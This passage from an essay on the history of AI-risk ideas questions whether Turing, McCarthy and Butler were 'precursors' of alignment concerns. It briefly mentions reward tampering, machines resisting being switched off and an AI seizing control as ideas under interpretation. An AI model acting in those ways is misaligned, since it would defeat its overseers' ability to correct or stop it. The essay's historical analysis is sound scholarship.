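- *McCarthy described reward tampering.* He could accept this, since his warning about the reward button lacks only the name.

In the 1960s Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher and historian of science, wrote that eagerness to find and celebrate precursors was a clear sign of being unfit for the critical study of science. A precursor is supposed to have travelled part of a road that somebody else later finished, and Canguilhem wanted historians to check first that it was the same road. Turing's 1947 remark about saying exactly what one means is a good example of why that check matters, since Turing was working towards a better notation for programs and not addressing the alignment problem.

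Looking for precursors also distorts what people notice. Someone collecting early warnings will quote the endings of Turing's two 1951 talks and overlook the "masters" in his 1947 lecture. A historian with other interests can be selective too. Gonçalves contrasts Turing's individually educated machines with today's AI, which he thinks concentrates power in a few hands, and his account focuses on the masters and pays less attention to the human species.

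These objections work best against claims about what an author intended or who influenced whom, but they don't rule out comparing arguments. For example, Hodges writes on The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook that an article by Bostrom on superintelligence gives essentially the same argument as Turing's 1950 paper. This comparison doesn't depend on Bostrom having taken the argument from Turing. A comparison can also show what the earlier text lacks, which someone looking for precursors has little reason to report.

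The author doesn't have to be serious, either. Butler called his theory absurd, but his points about dependence on machines can still be compared with later ones. The comparison still requires some interpretation, because somebody has to decide what the words mean before matching them. Turing was anticipating machines that resist being switched off only if "take control" in his sentence means seizing power, which is doubtful given his reference to *Erewhon*.
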